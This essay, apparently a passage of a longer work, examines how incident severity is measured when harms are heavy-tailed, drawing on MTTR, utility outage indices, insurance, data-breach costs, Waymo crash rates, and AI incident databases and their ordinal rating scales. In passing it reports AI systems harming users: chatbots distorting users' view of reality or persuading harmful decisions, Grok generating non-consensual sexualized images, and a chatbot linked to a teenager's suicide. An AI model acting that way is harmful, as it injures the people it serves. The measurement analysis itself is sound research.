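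Courtney Nash, who founded the VOID, repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In *Rethinking Reliability* (2022), she reports that the average got longer about a third of the time, even though the simulation had shortened the incidents. At other times it fell by far more than it should have. Her later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, describes one company with thousands of incidents that came close to a clear signal, but its MTTR was still sometimes wrong.

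Benninghoff then asked how many incidents would be enough. He used a log-normal distribution modelled on one of Davidovič's companies, with a median of 70 minutes, a 95th percentile of about nine hours and a σ of 1.25. He compared geometric means, which are averages of the logarithms converted back into minutes, rather than ordinary means. He counted a simulation as a success if the shortened group had the lower geometric mean and the difference was statistically significant.

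| Incidents in each group | Reduction in duration | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data before the change and 40 years after it to reliably detect a 10% reduction. That estimate uses logarithms, which suit the data, and comparing ordinary means would take more than twice as many incidents. The same distribution also explains Nash's result. With 100 incidents in each group, the group whose incidents were shortened has about a 35% chance of having the longer average.

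The Surfing Complexity blog post *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) concludes that MTTR "will forever be useless". It argues that the more reliable a system is, the more complex its remaining failures are, so engineers have to improvise and recovery times are unpredictable. Benninghoff agrees that companies should stop using the mean but thinks they should keep measuring durations. In his simulations, a company could detect a halving of recovery times with two years of data, and a comparison across many companies could detect much smaller differences.

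Nash found essentially no correlation between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents, so a long recovery isn't necessarily a harmful one. One company took 116 hours to resolve a minor incident that involved updating some logs. Software incident durations are therefore useful for showing what skewed data do to a mean, but they're poor evidence that the harm from software failures is heavy-tailed.

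Even when the mean recovery time is known exactly, it differs from what a system's clients experience, as Brooker (2026) points out. Suppose a service has nine outages of one hour and one of 91 hours. The mean is 10 hours, but the long outage accounts for 91 of the 100 hours of downtime, so a client who arrives at a random moment during downtime will probably encounter that one. The average length of the outage that such clients encounter is 82.9 hours.

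In general, this second average is the mean of the squared durations divided by the mean duration. For Benninghoff's distribution, the median outage lasts 70 minutes, the mean is about two and a half hours, and the average outage a random visitor encounters lasts about 12 hours. If durations followed a power law with a slope between 1 and 2, the ordinary mean would be finite but the visitor's average would be infinite. Brooker therefore dislikes trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values before averaging. They may be steadier, but they discard the outages that account for most of the downtime users experience.

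### When the mean is the right figure

A mean doesn't always misdescribe heavy-tailed data, because it still gives the right total where damage adds up, as money does. An insurer's expected payout is the expected number of claims times the mean claim. An insurer that used the median instead would underestimate its payouts and go bankrupt.

Suppose an insurer expects 10,000 claims a year from a log-normal distribution with a median of $1,000 and σ = 2. The mean claim is about $7,400, so the insurer should expect to pay $74 million. A budget based on the median would set aside $10 million. Trimming the largest 1% of claims before averaging would leave out 37% of the expected cost. The mean is the right basis for the budget even though it doesn't resemble a typical claim, and 84% of claims will be smaller.

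With this distribution the mean is also useful in practice, because the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $5 million, or 7% of the expected total. If σ were 3, the expected total would be $900 million and the standard deviation would be $810 million. The mean would still be the correct quantity for setting premiums, but the insurer could not learn it from a few years of its own claims.

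An infinite mean is more serious, because no premium is high enough for unlimited cover. Insurers can avoid this by capping what they pay. For Pareto losses with a minimum of $1,000 and a slope of 0.8, a cap of $1 million per claim gives an expected payout of about $15,900. Raising the cap to $1 billion increases it to about $75,200. With a slope of 1.5, the same increase in the cap raises the expected payout only from $2,937 to $2,998. So when the slope is below 1, the mean depends largely on where the losses stop, and past claims may contain very little information about that.

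## What AI incident reports publish

Public sources on AI incidents rarely publish a mean severity, which limits how often a mean can mislead readers. Most give counts, shares, rates or written accounts instead. The clearest exceptions are surveys of data breaches, whose headline figure is an average cost.

### Counts of incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports, combines reports about the same event into one incident. In March 2026 it had 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to MIT figures quoted in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, reports that the number of incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024.

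Such a count gives every incident equal weight, so a wrongful arrest and a billion-dollar loss each add one to the total. The count therefore hides the tail, even though it involves no averaging. A year with 300 trivial incidents looks worse than a year with 200 trivial incidents and a catastrophe.

It also leaves out whatever journalists didn't cover. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that all the reporting in the world captures only "a fraction" of the harm people experience. Similarly, NASA warns that the voluntary safety reports it collects from aviation can't show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out. Mengesha and colleagues think so many AI harms go unreported that a database's count is probably a reasonable lower bound for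 most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The page gives the output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. A combined total counts a death the same as something that could plausibly have caused one, though users can filter incidents from hazards.

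The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Severe incidents tend to stay in the news longest, so they are probably the most likely to be counted more than once. A language model also rates each event's severity when the event enters the monitor, so the rating doesn't reflect any harm that emerges later.

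Some publications turn these counts into shares. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's work, compares incidents with all the AI-related news events the monitor detects. The number of incidents is rising, but the ratio is stable. The ratio corrects for growth in news about AI, which isn't the same as growth in AI use. It also still counts every incident equally.

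Researchers who use the databases mostly count incidents too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged three databases into 1,901 incidents and compared them with what companies disclose, using the incident as the unit of analysis. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 499 incidents and reported how often each type of harm occurred. When they couldn't tell whether harm had happened, they assumed the worst case, so their frequencies include possible harms as well as actual ones. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong.

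Li and colleagues also note that a database of single events tends to miss harm that builds up slowly, such as the devaluation of human artists. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found a related problem when it tested rating schemes on the sexualized images that xAI's chatbot Grok made of real people without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of them an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them together would rate 4 or 5. The same images could appear in a database as millions of moderate incidents or as one severe incident, depending on whether each image had its own entry.

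### Counts by severity rating

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings, which a plain count lacks. The tracker now includes 1,600 of the database's incidents, and its charts can sort them by the highest severity rating each received in any category of harm. It also has ready-made filters for incidents rated "severe or catastrophic". These filters produce an exceedance count, one of the tail measures that critics of averages ask for, and the public can already look it up.

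The chart still treats all incidents with the same highest rating equally, so an incident rated catastrophic in one category counts the same as one rated catastrophic in five. Because catastrophic is the top level, the chart also doesn't distinguish the worst incident in the database from the mildest one rated catastrophic.

An older set of ratings comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Two people rated each incident independently. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the number of incidents with each label.

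| Overall severity of harm | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 46 |
| Minor | 19 |
| Moderate | 12 |
| Severe | 6 |
| Unclear or unknown | 16 |

These counts show that most of the rated incidents did little harm and a few did a lot, which a mean would not show. But CSET's definitions include near misses at every level above Negligible. An incident is Severe if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so some of the six rated Severe may have hurt nobody. Another field on the page records whether anyone died, and it is true for eight incidents. Its only values are true, false and unclear, so an accident that killed one person is recorded the same way as one that killed a hundred. A third field records total financial cost, but the page doesn't add up or average the amounts.

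The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which use CSET's later set of labels, count incidents by sector, basis of discrimination and how autonomously the system operated. None of the charts shows severity.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) used an export of MIT's tracker with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten types of harm. Building on an earlier one-dimensional index called AIH, they calculated Gini indices, which economists normally use to measure income inequality. Ratings were most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. The indices measure concentration rather than an average, and they come from the paper, not the tracker.

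*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for the 75 self-driving incidents in its overview. To account for severity, the paper adds up weights for the incidents instead of averaging them.

### Shares of users and conversations

AI companies know how many people use their products, so they can publish rates that can't be calculated from a news database. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be heavily emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Some users are in more than one group.

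A share like this gives every active user equal weight, so someone who mentions a plan once counts the same as someone who discusses it all week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a figure that gives more weight to people who write more. Neither figure covers what happened to the users afterwards or whether ChatGPT made things better or worse. Both measure distress among users, which isn't necessarily harm done by AI.

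A share is an average. If every user with signs of suicidal planning scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, the mean score is 0.0015. Because no score can be higher than 1, no single user can dominate the result the way a million-dollar loss dominated the ten-incident year. But OpenAI loses detail when it reduces each user's week to a yes or a no before calculating the share. CELID, the share of electricity customers who go without power for longer than a set time, also limits each customer's effect on the result and loses detail in the same way.

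OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low percentages considerably. Suppose 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and the detection system flagged all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users. The published share would be 0.15%, and a third of the users counted would have been flagged by mistake.

A company can also set the threshold higher and count only severe cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which a chatbot might undermine users' judgement. The most common severe type was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The paper also found cases in which users had acted on distorted advice. It describes its estimates as a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

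### Crash rates for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the best data, since US regulators require companies to report crashes and at least one company, Waymo, publishes its mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo also publishes crash rates for several levels of severity and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

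| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Each figure is the number of crashes at or above a given severity, divided by exposure, which makes these the most informative of the published statistics. A fatal crash also appears in the first row, where it counts the same as one that causes a bruise. The last row includes only the worst crashes, but it counts a crash with one serious injury the same as one that kills five people.

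Waymo's choice of figures favours the tail. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) says it refocused its website in June 2025 on the most severe outcomes because they directly measure safety. Comparisons for minor collisions are still available as downloads. An average severity for all its reported crashes would include many trivial bumps. In 41% of the crashes Waymo analysed for impact, which exclude those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the collision changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

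The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, looked at 736 crashes across companies that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, it estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. It had only crash counts for the other companies because their mileage wasn't available.

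Rates for the worst outcomes are based on very few events. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Applying Waymo's statistical method to three crashes gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. The upper end is far below the human rate of 0.21, so Waymo's rate is clearly lower, although its exact value is uncertain. The evidence for a single city can be much weaker. Waymo's rate in Atlanta is 0.00, which the company presents as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven there, and there is about a 15% chance that they would have had none.

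The last row can also lag behind the others, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. A recent severe crash could therefore appear among the injury crashes before it appears among the serious-injury crashes.

### Accounts of single incidents

Many disclosures contain no summary statistic. In November 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic revealed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. A written account like this can describe how bad an event was without scoring it or averaging it with milder ones. However, it leaves out every other incident, so readers can't tell whether the event was one of ten or one of ten thousand.

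People may treat an account as a measurement. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes an informal 2026 blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

### The average cost of a data breach

IBM publishes a yearly survey of data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at companies that suffered a breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* reports an average cost of $4.99 million per breach, up 12% from the year before and the highest figure on record.

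The survey also has averages for breaches that involve AI. Attacks that used AI, mostly deepfake impersonation and malware, cost $6 million on average, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Attacks that extract private data from an AI model averaged $6.07 million, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Breaches that involved "shadow AI", which employees use without their company's approval, averaged $5.39 million. These averages give each breached company equal weight. They cover the company's own costs, so they leave out most of what the breach cost the people whose data was stolen.

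IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) "excluded very small and very large breaches" from its headline average. The breaches it included ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records, so a theft of 50 million records would not have affected the average. The 2026 edition had a similar range.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* gives an idea of what is missing. It analysed "mega breaches" of more than a million records separately, partly to avoid skewing the figures for typical breaches. The average breach that year cost $4.88 million. Breaches of 1 million to 10 million records cost nearly nine times as much, and those of 50 million to 60 million records cost about $375 million, or 77 times the average. The table of contents for the 2025 edition doesn't list a section on mega breaches.

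The effect of the exclusion depends on how common mega breaches are. Suppose one breach in a hundred were a mega breach and the other 99 cost the 2024 average of $4.88 million. Including a $42 million mega breach would raise the average to $5.25 million, and including a $375 million one would raise it to $8.58 million. Including very small breaches would lower the average. If there were one $100,000 breach for every breach in the survey, and no mega breaches, the average would fall to $2.49 million. The published figure could therefore be too low or too high as an average for all breaches.

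Utilities do something similar when they leave major event days out of SAIDI and CAIDI. But IEEE's method excludes days based on how much outage time they caused, while IBM excludes breaches based on how many records they exposed, regardless of cost. Many utilities also publish their indices with major events included, but IBM doesn't publish a version of its headline average that includes mega breaches. Readers would need to know how often mega breaches happen to combine IBM's separate 2024 figures for them with the main average.

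As with South Carolina's outages in the year of Hurricane Helene, a median or a 99th percentile of the same data wouldn't solve this.

Trends in the average are also uncertain. Each year's survey covers a different group of companies, which IBM tries to match on characteristics such as size and industry. The 2025 edition states that margins of error can't be applied to the data because the sampling methods "weren't scientific", yet it attributes that year's 9% fall in the average to faster containment of breaches. That explanation may be right, but IBM can't show statistically that costs fell outside its sample.

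Insurers are another likely source of averages, and some of them may well have such figures for AI losses.

### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is true of IBM's survey but not of most public reporting on AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor mainly publish counts. OpenAI publishes percentages, which are averages only in the sense that any percentage is. MIT's tracker and Waymo's website already let people see how many incidents passed a given level of severity.

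The most prominent figures on AI incidents take little or no account of severity. A count of incidents has no median, so whoever publishes the count would have to record how severe each incident was before reporting one. IBM would have to include the breaches it now excludes before a tail measure could reflect them.

The premise could also become more accurate. MIT's export already has 30 severity ratings for each incident on an ordered scale, and anyone could average them in a spreadsheet. Whether the average would be meaningful depends on what the distance between two ratings represents.

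## Why AI harm has no equivalent of the customer-minute

Utilities can add outages caused by a blown fuse to those caused by a hurricane because they record both in customer-minutes. If 100 customers lose power for 30 minutes and another 10 lose it for 300 minutes, each outage comes to 3,000 customer-minutes. Dividing the total of 6,000 by the 110 customer interruptions gives an average interruption (CAIDI) of about 55 minutes. The same records also yield medians and percentiles, and allow comparisons between years or utilities.

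But a customer-minute measures lost service, not harm. A minute without power does more harm to a hospital than to an empty holiday home. *ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, 2025) presents a tool from Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, that estimates how much outages cost different customers. The first version of its new estimates uses valid survey responses from 3,026 households and 3,874 businesses and other organizations. Households answered questions about what they would pay for a hypothetical backup service. Businesses and other organizations reported lost production and extra costs, minus any savings, such as wages they didn't have to pay.

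| Length of outage | Household: cost per outage | Household: cost per customer-minute | Non-residential: cost per outage | Non-residential: cost per customer-minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $10.49 | $0.09 | $2,839 | $24 |
| 8 hours | $25.55 | $0.05 | $6,172 | $13 |
| 24 hours | $54.52 | $0.04 | $12,646 | $9 |

A two-hour outage costs 1,000 households about $10,500 in total and 1,000 non-residential customers about $2.8 million, about 270 times as much. Both outages add 120,000 customer-minutes to SAIDI.

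The cost of an outage also grows more slowly than its length. A 24-hour outage lasts 12 times as long as a two-hour one but costs a household only about five times as much. So for outages of up to a day, customer-minutes give the longer ones too much weight. The figures don't show whether this is also true of outages lasting several days, because the calculator doesn't use the one survey question about a three-day outage.

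So utilities don't have a true unit of harm either, and AI differs from them only in degree, though the difference is large. Two people who disagree about what an hour of electricity is worth will still agree that 1,000 customers went without it for two hours, and they can use Larsen's figures to convert that into dollars. AI incidents have no similar quantity that people can count before they argue about worth, because a wrongful arrest, a leaked medical record and a fake nude image aren't different amounts of the same thing.

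### What a rating can support

Incident databases that do more than count incidents mostly use severity ratings. These ratings are ordinal, meaning that only the order of the levels matters, so any five increasing numbers would work as well as 1 to 5. A conclusion drawn from the ratings should therefore still hold if the numbers are replaced by others in the same order.

Suppose one AI system has three incidents rated 1, 1 and 4 on a five-level scale, and another has three rated 2, 2 and 3. The mean ratings are 2 and 2.33, so the second system looks worse. If we relabel the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, the means become 4 and 2.33, and the first system looks worse. The median incident is at the lowest level for the first system and the second-lowest for the second, whichever labels we use.

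Percentiles and exceedance counts survive relabelling too, because they depend only on order. A mean rating makes sense only if the steps are equal, so that going from 1 to 2 adds as much harm as going from 4 to 5. (Medians have one small complication. With an even number of incidents, the middle two can fall on different levels, and there is no level halfway between Minor and Substantial. It is safer to report both.)

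### The dollar and death bands

Parts of MIT's scale come with quantities, so one can check whether its steps are equal. MIT FutureTech, a research group, printed a full version for a survey in which experts judged how severe the harm from AI might be by 2030. It covers ten types of harm, four of which appear here in shortened form.

| Rating | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
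|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained one | No more than minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
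| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state | Global collapse of democracy |

The steps are nowhere near equal. Each dollar band from level 2 to level 4 spans a factor of 100, and level 4 for physical harm runs from 100 deaths to a million, a factor of 10,000. The definition of level 2 for physical harm doesn't include the number of people hurt, so one broken leg gets the same rating as 10,000.

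The dollar bands also leave a gap, since level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. Thompson's MIT slides, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, close the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion. A $50 billion loss is therefore Severe in the slides but has no level in the other version.

The levels don't match across types of harm either. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the AI Incident Tracker and its ten types of harm, states, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". Treating the levels as equivalent would give inconsistent values for a death. Level 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, which would value a death at $1 million. Level 4 ends at a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion, which would value a death at $10,000.

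People can easily forget this warning when they use the scale. MIT FutureTech told its experts to choose the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm, and the tracker's charts can sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. Under both procedures, a 4 for financial loss counts the same as a 4 for deaths. An older scale in the AI Incident Database defined "Severe" to include both killing a few people and significantly disrupting finances, politics or civil liberties in a whole region.

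MIT has since added categories for psychological harm, harm to people's grasp of the truth, and the sexual exploitation of children. More categories make the ratings more complete but harder to combine into a single figure. The lowest level, Negligible, can also mean either that the harm was negligible or that no harm of that type was reported.

### A hundred losses

In an imaginary year with 100 AI incidents, all of them financial, 97 cost $5,000 each (level 1), two cost $10 million each (level 3) and one costs $5 billion (level 4). The mean rating is (97 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 4) ÷ 100, or 1.07, which is close to the rating for a $5,000 loss, but the mean loss is about $50 million.

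In a second year, 93 level 1 incidents cost $5,000 each and seven level 2 incidents cost $20,000 each. The mean rating is again 1.07, but the mean loss is $6,050.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Mean loss | $50.2 million | $6,050 |
| Total loss | $5.02 billion | $605,000 |

The first year's damage was about 8,300 times the second's, but the two years have the same mean rating. The complaint that averages conceal severe harm is right here, but the ratings are the cause, since nobody would call a mean loss of $50 million mild.

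For money, each step on the scale multiplies the loss by roughly 100, so a mean rating is more like an average of logarithms than an average of dollars. Such averages can be useful, as Ahmad and Dobson's logarithmic outage index shows. But multiplying a mean rating by the number of incidents doesn't give the total loss, and finding that total is the main reason to want a mean.

### An index built to avoid the problem

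In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) proposed an index called AIH for data that can be ranked but have no measurable distances between ranks. Higher values are meant to indicate more severe harm. They first applied it to nine groups of people, ranked for illustration from artists (lowest) to the general public (highest). Giudici and colleagues later applied it to the tracker's severity ratings, which run from 0 to 5 in the export they used. AIH is calculated in three steps.

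1. For each level, find the share of incidents at or below it.
2. Plot a point for each level. The horizontal position is that share, and the vertical position is the level's rank divided by the number of levels.
3. Join the points, starting from zero, and measure the area under the line.

There are six levels from 0 to 5, so a rating of r has rank r + 1. Let f(r) be the share of incidents with that rating. These incidents take up a strip of width f(r), over which the line climbs from r/6 to (r + 1)/6. The average height of the strip is (r + 0.5)/6, so its area is f(r) × (r + 0.5)/6. The shares add up to 1, and the sum of f(r) × r is the mean rating. Adding the strips therefore gives

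AIH = (mean rating + 0.5) ÷ 6

The index that was supposed to avoid treating ratings as numbers appears to be their mean, shifted and rescaled.

The published results fit this formula. If every incident had a rating of 1, the index would be 1.5 ÷ 6, or 0.25. (The derivation assumes straight lines between the points. A stepped line would have given about 0.17 or 0.33.) Giudici and colleagues report 0.2499 for direct environmental harm, and MIT says that only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1. Allowing for rounding, 0.2499 means that the ratings of the 1,498 incidents add up to 1,497. By the same formula, the reported 0.3063 for direct financial harm corresponds to a mean rating of 1.34, and the 0.3588 for malicious content, the highest in that column, corresponds to a mean of 1.65. Ranking types of harm by AIH gives the same order as ranking them by mean rating.

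Vei and colleagues show that AIH is a linear function of the Criticality Index, an older cybersecurity measure that they describe as computing an average rank.

Their case for the index is that people often agree on which harms are worse even when they can't agree on how much worse. Annotators may all place a financial loss between a minor inconvenience and bodily harm, yet disagree about the size of the gaps. AIH replaces the annotators' numbers with ranks, so labelling the top level 9 or 10 makes no difference. But the ranks are evenly spaced, which brings back the assumption of equal steps. Moving one incident from 1 to 2 raises AIH exactly as much as moving one from 4 to 5. In the example of the hundred losses, both years have an AIH of 0.262.

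Vei and colleagues also tested the index by randomly swapping neighbouring groups in the severity order, up to five times, and the ranking of harm types hardly changed. This is a fair test of whether small errors in the order matter, but it can't show whether equal steps are reasonable, because the steps stayed equal throughout.

The multidimensional indices in Giudici and colleagues' paper avoid the assumption because they use only the number of incidents at each level. However, one of them gives 0.462 when every incident has the same rating, whatever that rating is. Environmental harm ranks first on that index, with 0.461, because almost every incident did a negligible amount of it. The paper warns that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, but it also suggests that the indices could help identify harms that need more attention, and on this evidence they would draw attention to the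 wrong ones.

### How far reviewers agree

Even a median rating depends on people giving similar ratings to the same incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents. Each reviewer rated every incident for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings.

The pilot measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The kappa for severity was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair", two grades below "substantial".

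That is weak support for averaging the ratings, but the pilot was tiny, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when most ratings are the same. Suppose two reviewers each rate 95 of 100 incidents as 1 and the other five as 2, but no incident gets a 2 from both. They agree on 90% of the incidents, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study, which may well find better agreement.

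Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This suggests that models can do the rating about as reliably as people, but agreement among the reviewers was low, at 0.31. Mylius's earlier spot checks suggested that the tracker's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. On the dollar scale, one level is a factor of about 100, and two levels about 10,000.

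Mylius found that these differences were more common for qualitative types of harm than for quantitative ones. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* gives a reason to expect this. Tangible harm is easier to observe, so data about it are more consistent and less noisy. A mean rating across all types of harm would mix fairly reliable judgements about money with much less reliable ones about rights or dignity.

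People seem to agree more easily on what kind of harm occurred. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people classify each of 1,331 incidents involving children, and checked their agreement on a random 150. Agreement on the category of harm was 0.73, on a scale where 0.8 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. Agreement was 0.58 for flags that marked a plausible worst case where the harm couldn't be confirmed from reports. These figures come from different statistics and a different set of incidents, so they are only roughly comparable with MIT's 0.31.

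### Incidents with several kinds of harm

A single incident can also do several kinds of harm at once, and ordinal ratings of those harms can't be added up. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, when they took ten incidents step by step through a set of rules for deciding which ones need an international response. Apart from a few immediate triggers, such as a developer losing control of a system, an incident needed a severity of at least 4 and had to spread across borders to qualify.

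Two incidents caused trouble. One was the flood of sexualized images from Grok, and the other was psychological harm among chatbot users. Judged against the quantities in the scale, neither reached level 4 in any category, though both reached level 3 in several. The rules had no means of combining these ratings. Much of the harm, such as distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, didn't fit the descriptions of the levels at all. (The tracker's newer category for psychological harm may help with part of this.)

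Both incidents still qualified because another rule groups related events and rates each group as a whole. Gomez and colleagues don't fully explain how the groups reached level 4 when no single category did.

Any rule for combining ratings sets how much of one type of harm counts as equal to another. If three 3s made a 4, for example, then on MIT's scale one death, a $1 million loss and a data breach affecting a few thousand people could together equal the deaths of 100 people. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that even a shared severity threshold implicitly equates different types of harm, and that it tends to favour harms that are easy to quantify.

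We can compare some incidents without an exchange rate between categories. One incident is worse than another if it is rated at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. This rule leaves many pairs undecided, such as a 4 for privacy against a 3 for deaths. The tracker has a similar chart, which counts incidents rated moderate or high in several categories. According to MIT, that number almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

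### Money, deaths, life-years and people

The alternative to ratings is to measure every incident in a single quantity. Three cases from Jiao and colleagues suggest how well the main candidate quantities would work. In 2024 a fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. In 2023 students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

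| | Direct financial loss | Deaths | Healthy life-years lost | People directly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after chatbot use | Small | 1 | Decades | 1 |
| Fake nude images | Small | 0 | Depends on lasting effects on health | Every girl depicted |
| Handcuffed student | Small or none | 0 | About 0 | 1 |

Insurers would naturally measure harm in money, and courts already put prices on injuries and deaths. But counting only direct losses would miss nearly everything that matters in these three cases, so someone would have to set a price for each kind of harm. One way is to ask people what they would pay to avoid it, as Berkeley Lab did with households, but their answers depend partly on income. Larsen notes that expressing outage costs relative to household income may change which places seem to need investment most.

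Deaths are easier to verify and hard to dismiss. But a death count is zero for most AI incidents, including the other two cases here, and it gives the death of a child the same weight as that of someone with a week to live.

Health economists deal with the second problem by counting lost years of healthy life. They multiply the years lived in poor health by a weight between 0 and 1, then add the years lost to early death. Five years with a condition of weight 0.2 count as one lost year. This is probably the best available unit for physical and psychological harm, although people have to agree on the weights. It barely applies to the handcuffed student, who lost liberty but wasn't hurt, which is why Jiao and colleagues classified that case under autonomy.

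The number of people affected seems closest to a customer-minute, because anyone can count people without first putting a value on the harm. But it treats the handcuffing and the suicide as equal. People harmed by AI lose different things, whereas every interrupted utility customer loses the same service, and multiplying by time gives a reasonable idea of how much of it they lost.

Laws often avoid the choice by setting separate thresholds in separate units. California's SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms have thresholds for clients affected, duration, countries affected and cost. Separate thresholds work well for deciding which incidents to report without adding lives to dollars, but they don't produce a total or an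 average. An incident can also fall below every threshold, as when a breach causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but kills nobody and destroys no property.

Separate thresholds for human and financial harm can still imply an exchange rate if someone reads them that way. SB 53's thresholds would equate one death or serious injury with $20 million, while the bottom of level 3 on MIT's scale would equate one death with $1 million.

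### The missing denominator

SAIDI and SAIFI divide by the number of customers served, which every utility knows. An equivalent rate for AI would divide harm by exposure, but Mengesha and colleagues found that for most types of AI harm, figures on use either don't exist or aren't public.

Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the number of conversations about suicide and self-harm from the number of weekly ChatGPT users, the share of those users in the US, ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, and OpenAI's figure for how many users show signs of suicidal planning. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm and 1.5 in the exposure, a simulation gave a 59% chance that use grew from 2024 to 2025 while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both grew. In the remaining cases, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

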